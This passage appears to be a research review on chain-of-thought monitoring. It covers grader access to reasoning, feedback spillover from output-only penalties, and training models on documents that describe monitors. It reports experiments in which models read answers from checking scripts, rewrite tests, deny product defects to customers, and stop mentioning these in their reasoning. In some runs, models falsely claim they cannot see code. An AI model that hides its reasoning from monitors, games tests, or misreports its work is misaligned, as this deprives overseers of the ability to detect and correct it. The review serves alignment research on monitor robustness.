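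The monitorability score wouldn't detect it either, because the score stays the same if the model still writes as openly as before about hints, damaging actions and the other things in OpenAI's tests.

The affected share of all training in this scenario is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 15 trajectories in every million. (The review prints the product as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high. That would be the right figure for 1% of the affected trajectories, the share that a footnote in the review uses.)

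Fifteen in a million could still amount to thousands of trajectories. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, the trajectories in which the grader penalised the model for mentioning its goals would contain 150 million tokens. At an assumed average of 10,000 tokens each, that would be 15,000 trajectories.

The rest of the training doesn't necessarily dilute this pressure. Suppose four attempts at a task would all have earned a reward of 1, but the grader gives one of them 0 because of a sentence in its reasoning. Under GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each, so the update strongly discourages the attempt containing the sentence. (OpenAI may use a different algorithm, but any method that compares attempts will push in the same direction.) In the other 98.5% of training, where no grader sees the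 reasoning, such a sentence isn't penalised, but it probably isn't rewarded either. Unless writing the sentence helps the model with its tasks, that training won't counteract the penalties, and their effect will depend on how many times a grader has applied them.

The total of 15,000 assumes that the model keeps making the statements at the original rate, but the grader has fewer to penalise as they become rarer. The reviewer's rule that the effect of weak pressure is proportional to its strength also assumes simple training with small updates. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against the rule, but adds that the companies' own teams probably know much more.

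OpenAI addressed the question about scale by testing how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments put more samples under grading pressure than any of the affected released models had, and the amounts of training tested didn't change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer finds this compelling for properties of that kind. But a habit of occasionally mentioning bad intentions might disappear much faster than a confident tone changes, and the reviewer would like OpenAI to test something closer to that habit.

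OpenAI could also provide a more direct measurement by publishing the average difference between the scores of graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the usual spread of the rewards. Outsiders could use this to estimate how strong the pressure was, though they would also need to know how much training the model had, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

### How much reassurance the evidence gives

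Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI. Learning that graders had seen the reasoning would by itself have made the reviewer more worried about deploying these models, but OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of that added worry. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed statements about power-seeking or something similarly alarming.

OpenAI may be able to rule out the hypothetical example. If one in a thousand affected trajectories had contained a statement about seeking power, people or monitoring systems reading the transcripts might well have noticed it. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

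How convincing the post is therefore depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer thinks it looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes that the missing information would support the company's conclusion, but calls it "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people. After seeing a draft of the review, OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

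Even if the suppression happened, a monitor might still work well during deployment. A model that has stopped mentioning its goals may still have to plan a harmful action in writing, and the reviewer expects that its reasoning would reveal such plans about as often as before. The bigger problem would be that the developer knows less about the model. A stray remark about wanting power gives the developer reason to investigate a model before it acts. Without such remarks, a developer may release a misaligned model believing it is safe. The model might then cause harm in ways that need no written planning, or pass its faults on to later models that train on its outputs.

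### Poor processes and larger causes

Redwood Research's criticism of Anthropic is mainly about how the company develops its models. Redwood argues that after the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process so that no grader could see the reasoning again. Avoiding this mistake is fairly easy compared with what developers may have to get right later, such as keeping safety tests out of training or monitoring every important use of a model. Redwood expects mistakes to become more common as AI systems take over more of the development work, because those systems tend to do well on whatever someone might check and to miss problems that nobody is checking for.

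Redwood also credits Anthropic for reporting the errors, since outsiders couldn't have criticised them otherwise. It doesn't consider them typical of the company's safety work, because Anthropic wasn't relying heavily on the chain of thought and probably took more care over the more important parts of its plan. Anthropic largely accepts the criticism. It says the errors in Mythos Preview's development posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of ability, but the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The further leaks it reported in August support Redwood's point, although Anthropic may have found some of them only because it was looking harder.

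Redwood doubts that the accidents were the main cause of any weakness in the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect discouraged this. But he attributes most of that pressure to ordinary training on outputs, which can spill over into the reasoning because Claude doesn't clearly separate the two. He also thinks it plausible that Claude learned some of the habit from example transcripts early in post-training. The review of OpenAI's incident similarly suggests that the small amount of accidental grading may matter less than spillover and training on earlier models' outputs, both of which would remain even if developers prevented every such accident.

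## When only the output is graded

Even when graders see only the output, training still changes the chain of thought, because the output's score is used to update how the model writes both. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (Luke Marks, Jacob Drori and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect feedback spillover.

Training a reasoning model is meant to change its chain of thought, even when only the output is graded. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) describes a method for teaching a Llama 3 chat model to write out thoughts before responding. The judge evaluated only the responses, but the preferred and rejected examples used for training also contained the thoughts, so the model could learn which thoughts led to better responses. If a judge scores responses lower for containing a certain admission, the same procedure can teach a model which thoughts lead to responses without it.

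### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

A follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., ICLR 2026), describes two mechanisms.

The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its output, so training it to leave something out of the output can also lead it to leave that out of the reasoning. The researchers call this parametric feedback spillover. It should be strongest in a model that hardly distinguishes its reasoning from its answer.

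The other, conditional feedback spillover, occurs because each output token depends on the reasoning before it. A model that has just written "I'll read the answer from the test script" is more likely to mention the script in its answer. If the grader penalizes that mention, reasoning without the line tends to earn more reward, and the update makes such reasoning more common.

In an invented example, a model passes a task in all 100 of its attempts by reading the correct answer from the script that checks it. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 for the correct answer but loses 0.5 if the explanation to the user mentions the script. Half of the chains of thought mention the script. The explanation mentions it in 80% of those attempts and in 20% of the others.

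| Reasoning | Explanation | Attempts | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the script | Mentions it | 40 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Mentions the script | Doesn't mention it | 10 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Doesn't mention the script | Mentions it | 10 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Doesn't mention the script | Doesn't mention it | 40 | 1 | +0.25 |

Attempts score 0.6 on average with open reasoning and 0.9 with silent reasoning. The update therefore makes open reasoning less likely, even though the grader never sees the reasoning and the model cheats in every attempt.

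If the explanation had mentioned the script half the time regardless of what the reasoning contained, both kinds of reasoning would have earned 0.75 on average, and the penalty would have favoured neither. The penalty therefore affects the reasoning only because the reasoning predicts the output, which is also why the reasoning is useful to a monitor.

The pressure fades if the model learns to leave the script out of its explanations regardless of its reasoning. Suppose the explanation mentions the script 10% of the time after open reasoning and 2% of the time after silent reasoning. The difference in average reward is then only 0.04, down from 0.3. How much openness the model loses depends partly on whether it first learns to leave the script out of its explanations or out of its reasoning.

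### What happened to small models

Marks and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on simple puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would activate a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in its explanation. The word also became rarer in the model's reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared from the reasoning entirely.

In another task, the model had access to a terminal and had to submit the size of the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros. The researchers had added a random number to the expected answer, so the model could pass only by reading the answer from the checking script or altering the script. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning, with no loss of performance.

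However, Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, pointed out that a penalty on a word could simply teach the model to use that word less everywhere. In the discussion of the research note, the researchers said that the model usually replaced "ground truth" with "answer", which should not confuse a human reader.

They therefore also tried a penalty based on meaning. GPT-4.1-mini saw only the model's explanations, not its commands or reasoning, and marked down any that revealed the model was reading the script. Early in training, the model's reasoning mentioned reading the script. Later, the model attempted the puzzle again in its reasoning and didn't mention the script. In most attempts, its explanation claimed that it couldn't see the code, even though it read the code in the same turn.

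The ICLR paper used three settings and averaged ten runs for each result:

- In the terminal task, Qwen3-8B again had to take the answer from the checking script. One version penalised the word "verifier" in the output, and another used a language model as judge.
- In the hint task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had chosen at random. The prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that gave the answer. The model lost reward if its output mentioned the hint.
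- In the polynomial task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. It lost reward if its output contained the fully expanded derivative.

After training, Drori and colleagues applied the same check to the reasoning, where it had never affected the reward. In the terminal task with the judge, the check detected the script-reading in about 17% of chains of thought when training had not penalised the output, and in about 6% when it had. When they penalised the word "verifier", detection fell to about zero while the model kept earning nearly full reward. Detection also fell to near zero on the polynomial task. It fell sharply on the hint task, although the model still took its answers from the hint.

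Drori and colleagues found that detection in the reasoning fell whenever the output came to satisfy the grader and task reward rose. They didn't have to search for settings that produced this effect.

These detection rates measure something close to recall, the share of cheating that a monitor catches. When a model can succeed only by cheating, there are few honest successes that a monitor could wrongly flag, so the experiments can't show whether a monitor could still distinguish cheating from honest work.

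### Two possible remedies

The remedy for parametric spillover is to use one model for the reasoning (the "mind") and another for the output (the "face"). A penalty on the output can then change the face's behavior without changing the weights that generate the reasoning.

The remedy for conditional spillover, called reward targeting, changes the update. Write r for the task reward and p for the penalty on the output, and keep x, z and o for the prompt, the reasoning and the output. Ordinary training changes the weights so as to increase

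(r − p) × log π(z | x) + (r − p) × log π(o | x, z)

Reward targeting removes the penalty from the reasoning term:

r × log π(z | x) + (r − p) × log π(o | x, z)

In the invented example, every attempt earned the same task reward, so subtracting the average would make the reasoning term zero. The model would still learn to leave the script out of its explanations, but that penalty would no longer directly favour silent reasoning.

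Neither remedy fully prevents spillover on its own. If reward targeting is applied to a single model, training on the output tokens still changes weights that the reasoning uses. Using two models with the ordinary reward still gives the mind a higher reward when its reasoning leads the face to write a clean answer. In the earlier research note, using two models restored some mentions of "ground truth" in only five of ten runs. The researchers took this partial success as evidence that conditional spillover was also happening.

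The table shows the approximate results of using both remedies together. Training reward includes the penalty.

| Setting | Detection, penalty only | Detection, both remedies | Training reward, penalty only | Training reward, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, banned word | 0 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Terminal, judge | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Polynomial | near 0 | 0.26 | high | 1.0 |
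| Hint | low | similar to no penalty | high | close to 0 |

On the hint task, the two remedies together kept the reasoning transparent but almost eliminated the reward. Either remedy alone also kept detection high and reduced the reward less. The loss of reward is a serious limitation because the hint task is one of the clearer cases of concealment. The researchers chose the answers at random, so a model that did well must have used the hint.

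Running two models also takes more computation and memory, because the face has to process all the preceding text again when it takes over, and both sets of weights have to stay in memory. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the usual computation. Training took 30% longer in one set of early experiments, though a smaller face might reduce that. One commenter was somewhat hopeful because companies already pass raw reasoning to a separate model that summarises it for users. Korbak suggested a simpler approach, which is to give the reasoning and the output separate vocabularies so that they share less.

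### Beyond the tasks in training

A model that learns to obfuscate its reasoning when a grader penalises its outputs may also do so on tasks it was not trained on, as Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*. If it does, testing the reasoning only on the training tasks will not show how far the obfuscation has spread.

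Experiments that penalised the reasoning directly suggest that transfer is possible but not automatic. In the discussion of the research note, a researcher who worked on one of them described a model that lost reward for writing certain names in a reasoning task. It learned to use nicknames or filler words instead, and then did the same with names that had not appeared in training.

OpenAI found much narrower effects in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The researchers penalised a model the size of o4-mini for mentioning three topics in its reasoning, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly in one of 13 evaluations and didn't generally fall in the others. They suspect the effect was small because the topics rarely came up in the training data. If so, transfer may depend on how often the penalty applies during training, and a penalty that applies to many kinds of task would be more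 worrying than one limited to a single kind.

### When silence hides nothing

A phrase can disappear from a model's reasoning without making the model harder to monitor. On the polynomial task, training penalized the model for writing out the expanded derivative. The prompt included examples that used the product rule, which makes the expansion unnecessary, but the model didn't follow them before training. If the expansion disappears from the reasoning and the model still gets the right answer, it may just have switched to a method that avoids the penalty.

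A reader raised this objection, and Drori and colleagues accepted it. They now describe the polynomial task as a case where a penalty on the output greatly changed the reasoning, but not as obfuscation, because the behaviour they penalised really stopped.

When a topic is missing from a model's chain of thought, a monitor loses information only if the topic still affects the model's output. Suppose a company penalises its shopping assistant for naming a competitor in its answers, and the competitor's name disappears from the reasoning too. The monitor has lost nothing if the assistant no longer considers the competitor. But if the assistant still compares every product with the competitor's and adjusts its recommendation, the monitor can no longer see the reason for that recommendation. The chain of thought could look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone would have to change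 the competitor's price in the prompt and see whether the recommendation changed.

The concealment in these experiments was also simple. The models left statements out, or sometimes wrote that they had used one method when they had clearly used another, but they didn't learn to encode their reasoning. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier findings that models struggle to hide reasoning they need to write down, because the omitted statements weren't necessary for the task.

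### When the model thinks in its output

It isn't always clear where the reasoning ends and the output begins. Korbak and colleagues point out that when an ordinary chat model thinks step by step, all of its working is part of the output. A grader that reads this text is grading the reasoning directly, so training can affect the reasoning without any spillover from the output.

The line between reasoning and output is even less clear for agents. In the terminal task, the model wrote a short explanation with each command, and it read both the explanation and the command's result before its next turn. The explanation could therefore serve as working notes as well as output. A grader that penalises the explanation for mentioning the script also penalises those notes.

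Removing the text between the reasoning tags before grading therefore protects only that text. If an agent plans in code comments or in messages to the user, grading the output will shape the planning too. If Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Claude doesn't clearly separate its reasoning from its output is correct, both mechanisms would be stronger.

### Evidence from larger models

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind listed several reasons for caution in a comment on the research note. The cheat was so easy that the model needed little or no reasoning. The model trained on a single task and could have learned tricks specific to it. The researchers had sabotaged the task so that the model could succeed only by cheating. They had also removed the command from the judge's input, so the judge had little to grade except the admission.

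Shah also noted that the pass rate was lower with the penalty (82.6%) than without it (93.8%), as the judge's score for mentions of the script in the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13. This might mean that rewards that encourage concealment make models worse at their tasks, or that the penalty had partly worked and reduced cheating. Marks replied that these runs had lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a run of 40,000 episodes, the score fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, so longer training strengthened the concealment and recovered some of the performance.

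The later paper uses three settings, which addresses the complaint about a single task but not the concerns about easy cheats or model size. Korbak expects spillover to weaken as models get larger and receive more training in reasoning. Another commenter expects it to be weaker in models that distinguish more sharply between reasoning and response, and proposed telling the model that graders would read its output but not its reasoning, then checking whether the spillover shrank.

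Some larger models write differently in their reasoning and their answers. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning and then gave coherent answers. This is evidence that a clear style in answers does not fully carry over to reasoning, but a model could write messy reasoning and still have learned to leave out a particular admission.

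OpenAI's safety training of GPT-5 is another example. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two reward models that read the prompt and the final response, one scoring helpfulness and the other safety. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. In a sample response to a question about igniting pyrotechnics, GPT-5 declines to give specifications in its answer. In its reasoning, it openly notes that the request might help someone build an explosive device.

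This sample does not show that GPT-5 has no spillover. Earlier fine-tuning had trained the model to imitate reasoning that consults the safety policy, and noticing the danger helps it write a safe answer, so the reward favored keeping that part of its reasoning. Spillover is more likely to remove a remark that doesn't help with the task and makes the output look worse.

At a larger scale, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially lower monitorability in OpenAI's frontier models of 2025. That makes large, general damage from output grading unlikely for those models. But OpenAI's newer Astra model scored lower than its predecessors on the company's standard monitorability tests, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of output grading, so it can't show whether spillover contributed to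 the drop.

Grading only the output can even improve monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that it could rise early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, particularly when the data were diverse and included instruction-following tasks. They attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and the answers did not become more dependent on the reasoning. A check for correct answers also gives a model no particular reason to avoid admissions, unlike the penalties that Drori and colleagues used.

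### Misleading reasoning without a penalty for admissions

Training can also make a model's reasoning uninformative when no grader penalizes what the model admits in it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* trained three models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, using rewards computed only from the output. In one task, each model compared a response from Gemini with one from Claude. People had liked the two responses equally, but the reward favoured Gemini's.

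The models learned to favour Gemini in at least 93% of cases, but their reasoning rarely discussed which model had written what. A monitor scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on a version of g-mean² adapted for this comparison, and using a stronger monitor didn't help. The models had learned to act on a preference without needing to state it. Spillover, by contrast, suppresses statements that a model would otherwise have made, so removing penalties for admissions would prevent spillover but not this problem.

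Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found reasoning that misled a monitor. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for a behaviour, such as recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later, then tested it with instructions to do the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the instructions less often and wrote more justifications for ignoring them.

A monitor of the same size sometimes flagged a violation when it read only the answer, then approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This happened more often as training continued. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable monitor, made this mistake on at most two of 60 examples, however long training ran. Howe and Carroll point out that the reasoning could even be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, because the model may have convinced itself.

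### Why this matters for ordinary training

Even if a company withholds the chain of thought from its graders, it still has to grade outputs, because preference training and most safety training depend on those grades. Feedback spillover is therefore the most likely form of pressure on reasoning when the chain of thought is withheld as intended, and it could affect far more training than the accidental leaks did.

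The risk probably depends on what the grader has access to. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in its answer, the harmful behaviour is in the text that the safety model scores. A severe violation reduces GPT-5's reward to zero, however helpful the answer is, so the model generally has to change the answer to get a higher reward.

An agent's final report only describes its behaviour. Suppose a coding agent passes its tests by hard-coding two expected values. A reward model given only the report may score "all tests pass" higher than a report that discloses the shortcut, and the agent is rewarded for passing the tests either way. The terminal task was similar, since the judge was given the explanation but not the command. A grader that was also given the agent's actions could penalise the shortcut itself, if it can detect it.

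OpenAI has seen this kind of pressure affect outputs in its own frontier training. *Monitoring Monitorability* mentions a small number of cases in which an agent's final response contained text that fooled the company's monitors and seemed designed to fool a reward model. The paper proposes combining monitors that see different parts of an agent's work, since a misleading final response may not fool a monitor that reads only the reasoning. This protection weakens if the model also learns to write misleading text in its reasoning.

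Drori and colleagues recommend that companies deliberately produce spillover in frontier models, in purpose-built environments, and check whether their existing safety training causes it. They also ask any company that relies on readable reasoning in a safety case to explain what it did about spillover. A promise not to grade the chain of thought wouldn't be enough, because the models in their experiments were trained under that rule.

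## Training on documents that describe monitoring

Length penalties, monitor verdicts and output grades change a model's reasoning through reward. A model can also learn about monitoring from documents it is trained on, and may then leave out of its reasoning what the monitor is meant to detect.

The evidence comes mainly from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Researchers use a language model to write thousands of articles, memos and similar texts that treat some claim as fact. They then train another model on these texts, as in pretraining.

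### Teaching a fact with generated documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe a typical method. They write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document help stop the trained model from bringing up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

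One of the false claims was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model had absorbed it, researchers asked for code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents stating false facts generally used those facts in such tasks and defended them when another model argued against them. Models that had only read the facts in a prompt also used them, but often gave them up when challenged. Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity.

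Developers use SDF to shape models' values as well as their factual knowledge. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic trains Claude on documents about its constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. In one experiment, training on these documents and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution's content better than the same material rewritten as conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models get used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, while chat data mostly teaches them how to use what they know. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about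 how they should behave.

### From a description to behaviour

A model trained on documents that describe a monitor will change its reasoning only if it acts on a fact that is not in its prompt, without having seen examples of that behaviour. This is called out-of-context generalisation. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Taken out of context* with seven fictional chatbots, including Pangolin, which always answers in German. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of German answers, then asked it in English how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather.

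Training on 300 copies of the same description didn't work. With 300 different paraphrases, GPT-3 did what the description required 17% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots, compared with about 2% for the untrained model. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them.

Berglund and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point and an answer in German earned 10, though the prompt never mentioned German. A model already trained on descriptions of the Pangolin chatbot answered in German 88% of the time after 500 steps of reinforcement learning. A model trained on the same documents without those descriptions never discovered the bonus. The descriptions had led the first model to try German, and the reward then reinforced those answers.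 After this training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

### Telling a model about its monitor

In *Training on documents about monitoring leads to CoT obfuscation*, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) used SDF to teach models about monitoring. The models play a customer-support agent for a fictional company. The prompt contains internal engineering data, and a customer asks whether a product has a known defect.

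The researchers first train a model on documents that teach it to conceal defects from customers, then make two copies of it. They train one copy on more documents about concealment. They train the other on documents about a monitor that flags signs of concealment in the model's reasoning, and about the shutdown that follows detection. Both copies are trained on the same total number of documents, none of which contains an example of a chain of thought, and the training uses no reward. Any difference between the copies should therefore come from the content of the second set of documents.

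The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B as shares of all responses, including those in scenarios with no defect to hide. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Second set of documents | Deceptive, detected | Deceptive, undetected | Share of deception detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More on concealment | 44.7% | 1.7% | 96% |
| The monitor | 12.0% | 25.7% | 32% |

The copy that had read about the monitor deceived customers less often, in about 38% of responses instead of 46%, but the main change was that most of its deception went undetected. In scenarios with a defect, undetected deception rose from 3.1% to 50.9%. It also rose in the other seven models Haskins and colleagues tested.

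The model could have avoided detection by no longer using its chain of thought to plan the deception. To test this, the researchers switched reasoning off, and the two copies deceived customers in only 10.5% and 16.6% of responses. With reasoning on, the second copy's undetected deception alone reached 25.7%, so something in its written reasoning was still helping it deceive.

Haskins and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each chain of thought could have come from a scenario with no defect. The answer was no for 93.8% of the first copy's chains but only 38.4% of the second copy's. The second copy often wrote in general terms about what it should tell the customer, rather than discussing the defect.

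### Harder tasks and more controllable models

Concealment is easy on a yes-or-no question because the model needs hardly any reasoning to answer "no". In a harder task, the model had to build a complete command to steal login credentials. Training on documents about the monitor reduced detection by only 7.4% on the turns when GPT-OSS-120B stole credentials. On the other turns, which can give early warning of the theft but where the model had no need to mention it, detection fell by 22.5%. This fits the earlier argument that reasoning is harder for a model to leave out when the task requires it.

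Across the eight models, detection fell further in those with higher CoT controllability (the ability to follow instructions about how to reason). The correlation was 0.80, and it rose to 0.90 when Haskins and colleagues left out instructions about individual characters, such as capitalisation. Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The pattern was less consistent in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, whose models had no particular reason to hide anything. On a physics test, models that were better at avoiding certain words were less monitorable (a correlation of −0.55), while those better at adding text or changing style were more monitorable.

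Training can increase controllability by accident. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasoning for 15,000 mathematics problems in the voices of different characters, including "patiently skeptical Sherlock Holmes". After they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on this data, it became better at following other instructions about its reasoning.

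It also became harder to monitor, although the training data mentioned neither monitors nor concealment. When it carried out a hidden task alongside its main one, its average g-mean² was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the original model. Its average fell to 0.22 when the prompt told it to hide its reasoning about the hidden task. As in the credential experiment, the drop from the original model was smaller on tasks that needed written reasoning. Without an instruction to hide, the new model scored 0.07 below the original on physics problems that needed such reasoning and 0.16 below on those that didn't. Reading about a monitor is therefore one of several ways a model might come to omit things from its reasoning, and some of the others don't require a motive to evade anyone.

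### Adding reinforcement learning

Haskins and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-120B programming problems with a loophole that let it rewrite the tests. A monitor penalised the model when its reasoning revealed a plan to rewrite them. Baker and colleagues studied the same kind of direct pressure on reasoning, but here some versions of the model had already learned about the monitor from synthetic documents.

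Over five runs, those models learned to hack the tests undetected about 40% faster on average than the controls, even though both groups started at similar rates. The likely explanation, similar to that of the Pangolin experiment, is that a model that has read about the monitor may try a concealed hack sooner.

If so, correcting the documents later may not remove the habit. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, the model kept answering in German in situations the descriptions didn't cover, because the reward had replaced the descriptions as the cause of the behaviour.

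### The attempt to reproduce the effect

Anwar and colleagues repeated the defect experiment in October 2026, using an interim set of documents that Haskins and colleagues had released. They tested GPT-OSS-120B on 200 new scenarios, four times each. In scenarios with a defect, the original model disclosed it 98.8% of the time. After training on both sets of documents, the model disclosed it in 17.3% of attempts, refused or evaded the question in 27.1%, and denied the defect in 55.6%. In more than 90% of these scenarios, the model denied the defect at least once in four attempts.

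The monitor caught 39.5% of the denials and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the other attempts. The counts below follow from those percentages.

| Result on 800 attempts | Attempts | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Denials of a real defect | 238 | 94 |
| Everything else | 562 | 53 |

The g-mean² is about 0.36, not far above the 0.25 expected from a coin toss. But the experiment doesn't show how much of this low score came from training on documents about the monitor. Anwar and colleagues compare the trained model with the original GPT-OSS-120B, which denied defects so rarely that there was almost nothing to catch. They report no score for a model trained on the concealment documents alone. The evidence that the monitoring documents lowered detection still comes from Haskins and colleagues' comparison of the two copies.

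Anwar and colleagues could not reproduce the result on two other models. Qwen3-32B learned to conceal defects from customers but didn't learn to disguise its reasoning. Llama-70B didn't learn to conceal defects, so the experiment couldn't test whether documents about monitoring would have changed its reasoning.

SDF can probably teach these models facts, since Slocum and colleagues had used it to implant false ones in Qwen3-32B and in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The models may instead have failed to turn what the documents described into behaviour, which Berglund and colleagues also found harder than recall. Low controllability could explain the Qwen result too, but Anwar and colleagues don't report that model's controllability. Different training settings might also have worked. For now, the failures show that training a model on these documents doesn't reliably produce the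 effect.

### Whether the reasoning still predicts the answer

When a monitor misses a denial, the chain of thought may still be closely linked to the output. In the examples that Anwar and colleagues publish, the trained model often mentions internal reports, reasons that only public announcements count, and concludes that it should answer "no". A reader can predict the answer from this reasoning. It is closer to a rationalisation than to an omission, because it presents deception as following a rule.

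Their monitor counted reasoning as deceptive only if it clearly showed that the model knew about a real defect and planned to deny it outright. A reference to company policy or to withholding internal information wasn't enough. The monitor could read the customer's question and the reasoning, but not the engineering data in the model's prompt. That data would have revealed the defect, so the monitor would only have needed to predict whether the model was going to answer "no".

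Measured recall can depend heavily on the choice of monitor. Suppose a model denies real defects 100 times. In 40 cases it admits the defect in its reasoning and plans the denial, in 45 it cites a rule and concludes that the answer is "no", and in 15 it doesn't settle on an answer. A strict monitor that flags only explicit admissions and plans catches 40 denials. A monitor that is given information about the defects and predicts the answer from the reasoning catches 85. Both monitors read the same chains of thought, so the difference in recall can't come from a difference in coupling.

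A strict definition has advantages, though. An honest agent may also cite a confidentiality rule before it declines to answer, and a monitor that flagged every such rule would raise many false alarms. Some information also did disappear in Haskins and colleagues' experiment. A language model judged that more than 60% of the chains from the copy that had read about the monitor could have come from a scenario with no defect. A monitor without the engineering data would struggle with those chains under any definition.

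Scoring the same chains with several monitors is one way to separate the monitor's contribution from the model's. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) does this for prompts that nudge a model towards an answer, either openly or by implication. In one setting, only 27% of the implicit cases were caught by at least one of five monitor configurations, compared with 88% of the explicit ones, so the gap didn't depend on one monitor or one set of instructions. The same test on Haskins and colleagues' two copies would show how much of the fall in detection remains under a broader definition of deception.

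### Evasion, obedience or avoiding a topic

A reader who commented on Haskins and colleagues' post suggested that the model might be following a rule, with no intention to deceive the monitor. The documents about concealment had taught it not to confirm internal information to outsiders, and it might apply the same rule to its reasoning if it learned that an unknown monitor was reading it. The reader proposed checking the model's internal activations to see whether information about the defect was still influencing the answer.

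Haskins and colleagues leave open a simpler possibility, that the documents taught the model to avoid certain concepts. Their control copy doesn't rule this out, because it was trained on more text about concealment and none about a monitor. The two copies therefore differed both in the topics they were trained on and in what they had learned about the consequences of detection by a monitor.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate these in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims about graders. In one set of documents, graders rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. Both sets covered the same topics, so a difference in the copies' coding style had to come from the documents'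 claims.

Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents saying that a monitor reports concealment, and another on documents saying that the monitor ignores concealment and reports something else. If both copies stopped mentioning defects, the model would probably be avoiding the topic. If only the first copy stopped, it would be acting on what it had learned about the monitor.

A monitor that needs to know about the defect is equally hindered under either explanation, but the explanation affects how far the result is likely to generalise. If the model was obeying a secrecy rule, it might reason openly without that rule. If it was responding to what a monitor looks for, it could change its reasoning about any behaviour the monitor reports.

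### Whether ordinary training text could do the same

Researchers and companies publish a great deal about chain-of-thought monitoring, and some of it ends up in the text that models train on. For this text to have the effect that Haskins and colleagues produced, several things would have to be true:

- The model learns from the text that its own reasoning may be monitored.
- It has a tendency to do something that a monitor would flag.
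- What it has learned gives it a reason to avoid being flagged.
- It can leave the relevant statements out of its reasoning.
- The text is influential enough to change the reasoning, and the change survives the rest of training.

Current models probably meet the first condition, because public text describes monitoring in many different ways, and Berglund and colleagues' training worked because it included paraphrases. A model also has to recognise that the text describes it. Berglund and colleagues compare this to an actor with amnesia who reads a news story about himself without realising whom it describes. In 2023, their best model averaged only 9% accuracy when it had to combine facts from two documents. More recently, Højmark and colleagues report that several frontier models reason about their graders during training without special prompting.

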